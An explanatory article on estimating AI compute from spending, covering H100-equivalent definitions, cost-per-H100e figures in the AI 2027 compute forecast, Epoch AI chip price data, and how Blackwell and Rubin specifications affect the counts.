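# The dollar cost per H100-equivalent: converting AI capital spending into compute

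## What an H100-equivalent is and how spending is converted into compute

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, which they install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how much computing power, or compute, a company controls, but companies seldom publish this figure. They do publish their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Forecasters therefore estimate compute by dividing this spending by an assumed cost per unit of compute. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the amount of hardware whose specified peak performance equals that of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

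Two sources made the unit common. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimated the world's stock of AI compute at about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projected 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates chip sales in the same unit, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales above 15 million H100e. Dean and Epoch AI define the H100e slightly differently, and the difference matters more for recent chips.

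### Two definitions of the unit

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning the number of bits it uses per number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16) and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers (FP8). H100e counts use these speeds, which engineers call "dense". NVIDIA's H100 product page lists speeds twice as high, 1,979 trillion for FP16 and 3,958 trillion for FP8, each marked with an asterisk. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the marked speeds assume "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros in the data.

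Dean measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), a quantity that the US government uses to decide which chips need an export licence. The legal definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for one multiplication followed by one addition. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count that pair as two operations, so TPP is the dense speed on the datasheet times the number of bits. For an H100, this gives about 15,800 at either 8 bits (1,979 × 8) or 16 bits (990 × 16), because multiplying by the bits cancels the speed gained from shorter numbers. The rule's own example is its licensing threshold of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If a chip's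 TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

Dean calculates a chip's H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its total processing performance (TPP) by 15,800. He does not count chips as AI compute if their TPP is under 4,000 or if they have too little performance for their area of silicon.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset calculates a chip's H100-equivalent (H100e) by dividing its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, is worth about 0.66. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes the major AI laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats both to train models and to run them. It adds that the choice seldom matters, since peak speed usually scales inversely with bit length.

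Nvidia's GB200 follows that pattern. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists it at 2,500 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 bits and 10,000 trillion at 4 bits. Its TPP is therefore 40,000 at every bit length. The chip counts as 2.53 H100e whether we divide its TPP by the H100's 15,800 or its 8-bit rate by the H100's 1,979 trillion.

The two methods give different counts for the GB300, the GB200's successor. Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed by half, and its specifications work out to 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second per GPU. The FP8 and 16-bit floating-point speeds are unchanged from the GB200, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. The GB300 therefore reaches its highest TPP, 60,000, only at 4 bits. It counts as 3.8 H100e by TPP but still 2.5 by Epoch AI's method. A data centre with 100,000 GB300s therefore holds 380,000 H100e by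 TPP or 253,000 by Epoch AI's method, and at any given chip price, the cost per H100e is a third lower by TPP.

Dean himself compares Nvidia's generations by their FP16 speeds, and at 16 bits a GB300 is worth 2.5 H100s, the same as in Epoch AI's data. The figures differ when someone applies the legal definition of TPP literally. As long as laboratories do most of their work at 8 bits or more, the lower figure is more realistic.

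### From dollars to operations

The conversion has two stages. The first turns money into hardware:

H100e = capex × share spent on AI hardware ÷ cost per H100e

The second turns hardware into work done, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed:

FLOP = H100e × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak performance that a real workload achieves.

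Suppose a company reports capex of $50 billion and spends half of it, $25 billion, on AI hardware. At $25,000 per H100e, the company can buy 1 million H100e. Each performs roughly 10^15 FP16 operations per second at peak, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at 30% utilisation the whole fleet performs 9.5 × 10^27 operations, or about 10^28 FLOP, in a year. Dean likewise gives the leading AI company in 2025 an average of 1 million H100e and a budget of 10^28 FLOP.

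Every term in the chain is an estimate, including the share of capex that goes to AI servers. Capex also pays for ordinary servers and buildings, and the split varies by company. Using 2024 spending figures from the research firm Omdia, Dean put the AI server share at 33% for Amazon, 42% for Google, 50% for Meta and 55% for Microsoft. He then assumed higher shares for 2025, with Amazon's rising to 48%. Amazon had announced $100 billion of spending for that year, so this assumption alone raises its estimated AI server budget from $33 billion to $48 billion.

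Number format matters in the second stage because it does not cancel there. Someone who defines the H100e by its 8-bit speed might use 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in the last step, which doubles the total to about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP for the same hardware. Neither total is wrong, but a FLOP figure is only comparable with others in the same format. Dean gives the size of an early 2027 training run as 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 4 × 10^28 at FP8. Using the starred FP8 speed from Nvidia's product page is a mistake, and it makes the total four times the dense FP16 figure.

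Dean assumes 30% utilisation for a company's compute as a whole, but his figure varies by type of work: 35% for pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training), 20% for the later stages of training and 10% for serving models to customers. At 10%, the million H100e in the example would perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The cost per H100e doesn't change with utilisation, because it is a price for peak capacity.

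The example assumes that all the hardware runs for the full year. If the million H100e arrive at an even pace from January to December, on average only half of them are running, and the first year's output is closer to 5 × 10^27. Chips also don't start running as soon as they are delivered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of six weeks to six months between Nvidia booking a sale and the chips going live. A year's capex buys only that year's additions, so to get a company's total compute, a forecaster has to add the chips from earlier years that still work. Dean assumes that chips last about four years.

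### Which cost to divide by

"Cost per H100e" can refer to at least four different sums of money, and each one belongs with a different kind of spending.

| Cost | What the money covers | Spending it belongs with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-only cost | The AI chip or module | Purchases of chips |
| Hardware cost | Chips, servers and networking | Purchases of AI hardware |
| Full data centre cost | Hardware, plus land, building, cooling and power infrastructure | All capex on AI data centres |
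| Yearly rental cost | One year's use of hardware that another company owns | A year's cloud bill |

If the spending figure and the cost per H100-equivalent cover different categories, the compute estimate is off by the whole difference between them. For example, a forecaster who divides a company's full data centre budget by a chip-only cost counts the money for land, buildings and cooling as if it bought chips, and so overestimates how much compute the budget can buy.

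Epoch AI's sales data cover only chips. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI estimates the average price the final customer pays. For Google's TPUs, it estimates what Google pays its suppliers, chiefly the chip company Broadcom. These are different kinds of price because Google designs the TPU itself. Epoch AI warns that neither represents the full capital cost of AI hardware.

The price of a chip is not always easy to separate from the price of its server. Nvidia sells many of its recent GPUs in racks of 72, already wired together, so part of the rack's price covers networking. Nvidia's reported "compute" revenue doesn't isolate chip sales either, because it also includes some server parts. To estimate the price of such a GPU, Epoch AI compares reports of what the chip costs alone with the rack's price per GPU after subtracting an allowance for everything else in the rack.

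AI 2027's figure, which falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, is a hardware cost. Dean calls it "total cost of ownership", which normally means capital costs spread over an asset's life plus running costs. But he writes in a note to the figure that it includes servers and networking and excludes cooling and power.

Rental is the odd one out, since it is a price per year and not a price per machine. It matters because some of the largest users of compute own very little of it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, and their bills show up as running costs instead of capex. For these companies Epoch AI uses another formula:

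H100e = yearly cloud spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year and paying about $1.95 per H100e-hour, or roughly $17,100 per H100e-year. That implies some 209,000 H100e.

Dividing a yearly rental bill by the purchase price per H100e gives a meaningless result, but the error is easy to miss because the yearly rental cost and purchase price per H100e are similar in size. In Dean's forecast, the leading AI company spends $12.5 billion on compute in 2025 and has the use of 1 million H100e, which is $12,500 each for the year. His hardware cost for 2025 is $25,000 per H100e, so dividing the company's spending by that price would give 500,000 H100e, half the forecast amount.

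OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts, which provides a check on the spending method. Epoch AI converted that capacity to H100e using the electricity each type of chip needs. For the end of 2025, the power method gave 1.74 million H100e and the spending method 1.64 million, which is close for estimates of this kind. For the end of 2024, they gave 384,000 and 506,000, so the spending figure was about a third higher. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because the spending method has to infer what OpenAI was paying in December from full-year totals.

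### What peak performance leaves out

An H100e count reflects chips' specifications rather than their performance in use. Epoch AI considers operations per second the single most useful measure of a chip but calls it an "imperfect proxy" for real performance. Dean similarly judges that TPP is most directly relevant to training and is a strong but looser guide to inference, which means running a finished model.

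Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, is the main reason for the difference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory, and much of its arithmetic capacity can sit idle while it does. Dean therefore estimates inference in units of an H100's bandwidth, which he sets at 3.6 terabytes per second, instead of in H100e. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but it has 1.3 times the bandwidth. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate, has the bandwidth of 5,800 H100s but only about half the memory of one, so a large model has to be spread over many WSE-3s.

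The H100e count also excludes networking. In a GB200 rack, every GPU has a direct link to the other 71. SemiAnalysis credits these links for the rack's lead in serving large "mixture-of-experts" models, whose parts are spread across dozens of chips and constantly exchange data. The same GPUs would have the same H100e total if they were outside the rack and connected by slower links.

NVIDIA cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks from April 2026 in which a B200 served one open model for roughly $0.02 per million tokens, against $0.09 on an H100, a 4.5-fold saving. Dean's forecast counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100e. Some of the saving may come from software, since the two chips ran different serving programs, and the comparison can't be used to separate the effect of the software from that of the chip.

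All of this matters more for agents, AI systems that work through long tasks in many steps. Agents return to the same long text repeatedly, so a data centre can avoid much of the arithmetic by storing earlier results and sending each request to the machine that already holds them. SemiAnalysis calls agentic inference "inherently a systems problem", one that depends on memory capacity, transfers between machines and the software that routes requests. The effect shows up in global totals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 analysis which found that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. On those figures, the average H100e could do almost 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier.

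## The cost per H100-equivalent in the AI 2027 compute forecast

In Dean's forecast, the cost of an H100e falls by 70% between 2023 and 2027, while yearly output grows thirtyfold and yearly spending ninefold. The first three rows below come from his forecast. The fourth is his spending divided by his output, and the fifth is the fourth row minus his cost per H100e.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
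|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost per H100e | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| H100e produced | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Total AI data centre spending | $110B | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Implied full cost per H100e | $55,000 | $54,000 | $36,400 | $24,000 | $16,700 |
| Implied infrastructure cost per H100e | $5,000 | $14,000 | $11,400 | $4,000 | $1,700 |

The fourth row gives the full data centre cost because the spending total includes cooling, power and other infrastructure. Taking Dean's label for the first row, "total cost of ownership", literally would mean dividing all $400 billion of 2025 spending by $25,000. That gives 16 million H100e, but the forecast has the industry making 11 million.

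The infrastructure row moves erratically, especially relative to electricity, which largely determines how much building and cooling a data centre needs. Dean estimates that the power requirement of the world's AI data centres rises from 5 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 to 9 GW in 2024, 15 GW in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW in 2027. His totals imply infrastructure spending of about $17.5 billion per new gigawatt in 2024, $21 billion in 2025, $7 billion in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027. Companies pay for buildings before the chips arrive, so some of the earlier spending may be for later capacity, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold drop between 2025 and 2027. At the 2024 rate, the 33 GW added in 2027 would need about $580 billion of infrastructure, and total spending that year would be closer to $1.5 trillion than $1 trillion. The implied full cost of $16,700 is therefore probably too low, even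 if the hardware cost of $15,000 is right.

### The world total comes from chip supply

Dean estimated global AI compute by multiplying the amount of AI silicon the industry could produce by the performance of each unit of silicon, rather than by dividing world spending by the cost per H100e. Multiplying the resulting number of H100e by the cost per H100e then gives total spending.

Two manufacturing steps limit the supply of silicon in Dean's model: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Dean expected manufacturers to double their raw capacity for both each year. He divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, and arrived at growth of about 1.65x a year. He didn't expect a shortage of silicon wafers before 2028. In 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that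 makes most of these chips.

The AI 2027 compute forecast projects that Nvidia's Rubin chip will be six times as fast as an H100 and have 2.4 times the silicon, a 2.5-fold gain in performance per unit of area over three years, or about 1.35x a year. Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives a little over 2.2, close to the forecast's 2.25x yearly growth in world compute. For 2027, it projects that the industry will make silicon equal in area to 25 million H100s, with 2.4 times the H100's performance per unit of area, which comes to 60 million H100e.

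An error in the cost doesn't change this quantity. If hardware cost $30,000 per H100e in 2027, the model would still forecast 60 million H100e, but the hardware bill would double from $900 billion to $1.8 trillion. Dean expects AI developers' growing revenue to sustain demand, and a large enough error in the cost would put that assumption in doubt.

In the supply model, nearly all of the fall in cost per H100e comes from faster silicon. Multiplying each year's cost per H100e by that year's performance per unit of silicon gives the price of an H100-sized piece of silicon, including its share of the server and network. That price stays about the same, at roughly $33,000, $36,000, $31,000, $33,000 and $36,000 in successive years. If Nvidia or the memory makers raised their prices per unit of silicon, the cost per H100e would be higher than forecast even if every technical projection came true.

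### Company totals come from budgets

The cost matters more in the estimates for individual companies. For 2024, Dean took Omdia's figures for spending on AI servers, estimated how many H100e each company had acquired, and divided the spending by that number to get the cost per H100e. For 2025 he had budgets but no purchases to count, so his estimates of how many H100e each company would acquire depend on what he expected one to cost.

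| Buyer | AI servers, 2024 | H100e added | Cost per H100e | AI servers, 2025 | H100e added | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $32B | 800,000 | $39,000 | $56B | 2.4M | $23,000 |
| Amazon | $26B | 700,000 | $37,000 | $48B | 2.2M | $22,000 |
| Google | $22B | 1M | $22,000 | $44B | 2.2M | $20,000 |
| Meta | $20B | 550,000 | $36,000 | $35B | 1.6M | $22,000 |
| xAI | $7B | 200,000 | $37,000 | $30B | 1.3M | $23,000 |

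Dean attributes Google's low cost in 2024 to its TPUs, which were already in their sixth generation. Microsoft and xAI bought almost entirely from Nvidia, while Amazon and Meta had less mature chips of their own. Google's advantage nearly disappears in 2025. The other four companies' costs fall by about 40%, which fits a move from the H100 to the B200, but Google's falls by only 9%.

For four of the 2025 budgets, Dean assumed that AI servers would take a larger share of capex than in 2024. Besides Amazon's 48%, he used 70% of Microsoft's announced $80 billion, 58% of Google's $75 billion and 54% of Meta's $65 billion. Had he kept the 2024 shares, the four companies would have had $141 billion for AI servers instead of $183 billion. At his costs per H100e, the difference would buy about 1.9 million H100e.

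These higher shares may explain why the company table and the world table are hard to reconcile. The five companies add 9.7 million H100e in 2025, or 88% of the 11 million produced, up from 65% in 2024. That leaves 1.3 million for Oracle, CoreWeave, all buyers in China and everyone else. At $25,000 each, the world's 11 million H100e cost $275 billion, of which the five companies pay $213 billion. The other buyers would then spend $62 billion on their 1.3 million, or about $48,000 per H100e, although many of them buy the same Nvidia chips.

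With the 2024 shares, the five companies would add about 7.8 million H100e, or 70% of output, which is much closer to the year before. Using the world cost of $25,000 per H100e for all five would also bring the total closer, since their budgets would then buy 8.5 million. Both changes reduce how much compute a given amount of capex buys, so a forecaster who uses the company figures is likely to overestimate it.

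### The price trend behind the path

Dean gives several rates for the annual improvement in price-performance, or computing performance per dollar. He uses 1.4x in one place, 1.5x in another, and 1.2x for 2027 in a footnote. The fall from $50,000 to $15,000 works out to about 1.35x a year.

Dean based the rates mainly on successive Nvidia chips. Price-performance doubled in the 16 months between the A100 and the H100, a pace he considers unusually fast. He expected the B200 to cost 1.3 times as much as the H100 and have 2.5 times the performance, a 1.9-fold improvement in price-performance over about 20 months, or 1.5x a year. For 2027 he lowered the rate to 1.2x because he expected fiercer competition for chips to push up prices. Two years at 1.5x and one at 1.2x average 1.4x a year.

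Starting from $40,000 in 2024, these rates give $26,700 in 2025, $17,800 in 2026 and $14,800 in 2027. They largely agree with Dean's table, which has $25,000, $20,000 and $15,000. The table's average rate of decline over four years is lower because it includes 2024, when the cost fell only from $50,000 to $40,000. In the text, Dean divides the leading company's 3.4x yearly growth in compute by 1.5 and reports spending growth of 2.4x, but the correct result is about 2.3x. Getting 2.4x requires dividing by 1.4. Epoch AI's measured trend for chips since 2023, 1.49x a year, is close to Dean's higher rate of 1.5x.

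Dean's costs for particular chips, which again include servers and networking, are another check of his yearly figures. He puts an H100 at $40,000 and a B200 at $50,000. Since a B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, it costs $20,000 per H100e, exactly his figure for 2026. His $25,000 for 2025 is the average cost for a fleet that gets three quarters of its performance from B200s and the rest from H100s. The $50,000 for 2023 also makes sense as an average, because only 650,000 of the 1.2 million H100e that Nvidia shipped that year were actual H100s. Most of the others were A100s, which offered less performance per dollar, or versions for the Chinese market.

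The figure of $15,000 per H100e for 2027 is more speculative. Dean priced a future Rubin chip, the "R200 Ultra", at $100,000. If it has six times the performance of an H100, as he projects for Rubin, it costs $16,700 per H100e. Cheaper chips designed by the AI companies themselves could lower the average. He imagines a 2027 chip for running models that costs $600,000 and has the performance of 100 H100s. That is only $6,000 per H100e, partly because the company pays no profit margin to an outside designer. A fleet with five sixths of its performance from Rubin and one sixth from the in-house chip would average about $15,000.

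### The leading company's yearly bill

The forecast also follows a single leading AI company, modelled on OpenAI. Dean gives two versions of the company's yearly compute rental costs, one in his section on compute use and the other in his section on finances.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average H100e in use | 250,000 | 1M | 4M | 10.75M |
| Compute bill, usage section | $5.4B | $12.5B | $30B | $120B |
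| Bill per H100e | $21,600 | $12,500 | $7,500 | $11,200 |
| Compute bill, finance section | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |
| Bill per H100e | $24,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 | $9,300 |

The $5.4 billion for 2024 is OpenAI's expectation, as reported by The New York Times. Spread over 250,000 H100e, it comes to about $2.50 per H100e per hour. After 2024, the usage and finance sections give different rents. In the usage section, the yearly rent falls to $7,500 per H100e in 2026 and then rises by half, even though hardware gets cheaper in the same year. The finance section's rent is more believable because it falls every year and stays between 50% and 64% of the hardware cost.

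Actual spending has exceeded both. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI also cites outside forecasts of data centre capacity that imply roughly fourfold growth in OpenAI's H100e during the year, from its own estimate of 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If those forecasts are right, OpenAI would average about 4 million H100e in 2026, the same as in Dean's forecast, but the rent would be about $12,500 per H100e, well above his $7,500 or $10,000.

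Purchase cost matters to the leading company once it starts building its own data centres, which Dean expects in late 2026 and 2027. He projects that it will spend about $90 billion, excluding the cost of designing its own chips, to acquire 6% of the world's AI compute. With a world total of 100 million H100e, that is 6 million H100e at $15,000 each, the same as his hardware cost for 2027.

### How the forecast has held up

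The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, but that compute growth was "mostly on pace". The possible exception was the largest training run. The project's best guess was that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though it was very unsure. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute, so the project averaged its results by category to keep compute from dominating the overall score.

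This result is only weak evidence about the cost per H100e. The forecast derives world compute from chip supply, so compute could grow on pace even if every H100e cost twice as much as Dean expected.

Independent counts suggest that Dean was also less accurate about the level of compute than about its recent growth. He forecast a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted just over 15 million in early January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Yet according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the stock has grown by about 3.3x a year since 2022, faster than the 2.25x in the forecast. The stock could have grown faster than forecast and still ended up smaller if the forecast started too high. Growth of 3.3x during 2025 would put the stock at the end of 2024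 at about 4.5 million H100e, roughly half of Dean's 8.5 million. If so, the money spent up to then bought fewer H100e than he thought, and the early costs in his table may be too low.

The AI Futures Project has since lowered its forecast for the end of the decade. Europe 2031, a separate scenario project that draws on its work, says the 2025 forecast was for 435 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the newer figure as 300 GW. Europe 2031 expects growth to slow mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A forecast in gigawatts doesn't require a cost per H100e.

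The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which governments agree to slow AI development, may use a newer cost assumption. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, but Dean led its compute modelling. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a rule in the scenario's 2029 chapter requires companies to declare their chips if they have bought more than 10,000 H100e, worth about $100 million. That is $10,000 per H100e, which would take an improvement of only about 1.2x a year from $15,000 in 2027. Within a year the rule extends to holdings of about 2,800 H100e, worth roughly $18 million, or $6,400 each. Hamamoto doesn't say whether these amounts include servers and networking, and the lower one may be the value of used chips, not the price of new ones.

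## Chip prices per H100-equivalent from the A100 to Rubin

Dean's cost path includes servers and networking, but the chip is the largest item. According to Epoch AI's figures, the chip-only cost per H100e in 2025 ranged from about $4,400 for one of Google's TPUs to more than $80,000 for a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

### How Epoch AI estimates prices

Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue from AI computing products, but not how many of each chip it sold or at what price. Epoch AI splits the revenue among products using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, then divides each product's revenue by an estimated price to get the number of chips. The prices come from news reports and analysts, who often disagree. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts estimated the H100's price at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later, SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Nvidia was selling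 it for $20,000 to $23,000. Epoch AI uses about $30,000 for 2023, $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The Hopper generation includes the H100 and the similar H200. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion in revenue to Hopper and estimates that 4.3 million chips were sold, so its average price is closer to $30,000. Huang gave round numbers, which are too imprecise to determine which average is right. For Blackwell, the next generation, his figures imply that 3 million chips had been sold by October 2025, compared with 2.54 million in Epoch AI's model. If price alone explained that gap, Blackwell chips would cost about 15% less than Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI may also have attributed too little revenue to Blackwell or underestimated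 sales of its cheaper versions.

Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia sells most of these chips in racks. Epoch AI estimates the GB200's price at $33,000 to $42,000. It adds 10% to 20% for the GB300, mainly because that chip has about 100 gigabytes (GB) more memory. At $15 per GB, the extra memory costs Nvidia $1,500. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the sale price left after production costs, is about 75%, so maintaining that margin on the extra memory adds $6,000 to the price.

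For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and gets $1,600 to $1,900 for a TPU v6e. It then assumes that Broadcom, the supplier, keeps a gross margin of about 60%, which makes the price 2.5 times the production cost, or roughly $4,100. The same method gives $12,000 for the newer TPU v7, for which outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000. There is less evidence for the $4,000 price of Amazon's Trainium2, which comes from SemiAnalysis alone.

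### The cost per H100e, chip by chip

Epoch AI's price study scores each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Dividing $26,000 by the score gives the chip-only cost per H100e. The study measures performance by TPP. It adjusts prices to constant 2025 dollars, so costs for earlier years are slightly higher than what buyers paid at the time.

| Chip | Sales period | Price per chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Chip-only cost per H100e |
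|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2023 | $12,000 | 0.63–0.65 | $40,000–$41,000 |
| H100 | 2023 | $30,000 | 0.80–0.82 | $32,000 |
| H100 | 2024 | $28,000 | 0.89–0.90 | $29,000 |
| H100 | 2025 | $26,000 | 0.98–1.00 | $26,000 |
| H20 | 2024–2025 | $12,000 | 0.31–0.32 | $81,000–$84,000 |
| GB200 | 2024–2025 | $37,000 | 1.72–1.76 | $15,000 |
| GB300 | 2025 | $43,000 | 2.30–2.33 | $11,000 |
| Trainium2 | 2024–2025 | $4,000 | 4.19–4.38 | $6,000 |
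| TPU v6e | 2024–2025 | $4,100 | 5.68–5.88 | $4,500 |

The cost per H100-equivalent falls across Nvidia's main chips because performance grows faster than price. A GB200 costs about 40% more than an H100 did in 2025 and has 2.5 times the performance.

The H20 is an outlier because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to comply with US export limits. Cost per H100e is a poor measure of value for such a chip. The H20 has only 15% of an H100's peak performance, yet Chinese companies bought more than a million of them, both because they had few alternatives and because they wanted the memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the US think tank IFP, rates the H20 as highly competitive on price for some inference work.

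### Why in-house chips look cheap

A TPU v6e costs less than a third as much per H100e as a GB200, and most of that difference is profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU in a GB200 system, costs about $6,400 to make, or roughly $2,500 per H100e. A TPU v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make and counts as 2.3 H100e, so its production cost is $2,000 to $2,400 per H100e, close to the B200's.

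The purchase prices differ because Google pays only Broadcom's margin, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's. Epoch AI warns that this makes TPUs and Trainium chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. If Broadcom and Google sold the TPU v7 at a 75% margin, it would cost around $20,000, or $8,700 per H100e instead of about $5,000. Google also pays its own chip designers, whose salaries are not in the price it pays Broadcom. The low figures are therefore useful for estimating how much compute Google can buy for itself, but not how much a customer can rent, because the rent includes Google's margin too.

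AMD sells to outside customers, as Nvidia does, but its MI300X cost about $9,500 per H100e, a third of what an H100 cost in 2024. Epoch AI's sales data put the chip at $12,500 and 1.32 H100e. Buyers still spent far more on H100s, probably partly because of software, which affects how much of a chip's peak performance customers can use.

In-house chips don't get cheaper per H100e with every generation either. In the same data, the cost falls from $13,600 for the TPU v5e to $4,400 for the v6e, then rises to $5,000 for the v7, a larger chip that Google designed with training in mind.

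### The average across all purchases

Most forecasts need an average cost across the chips that companies buy. Epoch AI's study covers sales of 24 chips from 2023 through 2025. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total money spent on them, so each chip counts in proportion to its share of spending.

Adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. Without the adjustment, the rate is 45%.

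The study gives its endpoints in bit-operations per second, the quantity that TPP counts in trillions. An H100 performs about 1.58 × 10^16 of these, so:

cost per H100e = 1.58 × 10^16 ÷ bit-operations per second per dollar

In the first quarter of 2023, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second, or about $28,000 per H100e. By the end of 2025 it bought 1.4 × 10^12, or about $11,300 per H100e. The 2023 average was lower than the H100's own cost because Google's cheaper TPUs made up a sizeable share of what was then a small market.

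Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly chose the H100, and then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 averaged 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Because growth was so uneven, the 49% rate is risky to extrapolate over short periods. Growth between the first and last quarters was only about 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because it also reflects the low quarters just before the jump and the high ones just after it. At 49% annual growth, a starting price of $28,000 would have fallen to $9,400 by the end of 2025, well below the actual $11,300.

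### What number format does to the GB300

The GB300's low cost per H100e depends on its 4-bit speed. It counts as 3.8 H100e by TPP but only 2.5 by 8-bit performance, so its $43,000 price works out to $11,300 or $17,000 per H100e. The GB200 costs about $14,600 per H100e by either measure. For a company working at 8 bits, the GB300 is therefore the more expensive way to buy arithmetic, since it costs $6,000 more than the GB200 and adds memory but no speed.

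Nvidia's specifications conflict on this point. One page lists 720 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) of FP8 for a rack of 72 GB300s and labels the figure "without sparsity". If correct, that would be 10,000 trillion operations per second per chip, double the 5,000 trillion that IFP and SemiAnalysis use, and would cut the cost to about $8,500 per H100e. The label is almost certainly wrong. Nvidia lists the same 720 petaflops for the GB200 rack as both its FP8 speed and its dense FP4 speed, but dense FP8 on that chip should be half as fast as dense FP4.

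The value of the 4-bit speed depends on how much work companies do at 4 bits. IFP's industry contacts said in December 2025 that developers were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic to speed up training. OpenAI had stored parts of its open GPT-OSS models in 4 bits, but the models' calculations mixed in higher precision and so couldn't use the faster circuits. The benefit for inference was partial, because older chips can also store a model in 4 bits and calculate in 8, which eases the same memory bottleneck. IFP concluded that TPP can mislead as a way to compare Hopper with Blackwell.

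Counting the GB300 by its 8-bit speed, with every other chip unchanged, also lowers the growth rate in Epoch AI's quarterly figures from 49% to about 40% a year. On this basis, the average cost at the end of 2025 was $13,600 per H100e, the same as in the previous quarter. The fall in cost paused mainly because Google's spending on the cheap TPU v6e dropped from $3.0 billion to $1.6 billion between the two quarters.

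### Rubin

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, began shipping in 2026. NVIDIA's final specifications list 35 petaflops of dense 4-bit performance and 17.5 petaflops of dense 8-bit performance per GPU. Either figure gives a TPP of 140,000, and Rubin counts as 8.8 H100e by both TPP and Epoch AI's method, so the disagreement over the GB300 does not recur. There is a larger discrepancy at 16 bits, where Rubin's 4 petaflops equal only 4 H100e. Dean had projected six times the performance of an H100, which is between the 16-bit figure and the 8.8 H100e.

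Two other published numbers overstate Rubin's speed. Nvidia advertises 50 petaflops for 4-bit inference, but notes in a footnote that this is a sparse figure. Using it would make a Rubin GPU worth 12.6 H100e. According to 卜's Chinese-language article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, the investment research firm Bernstein credits a 72-GPU rack with 2,520 petaflops at FP8. Nvidia lists 2,520 petaflops as the rack's 4-bit speed and 1,260 as its FP8 speed.

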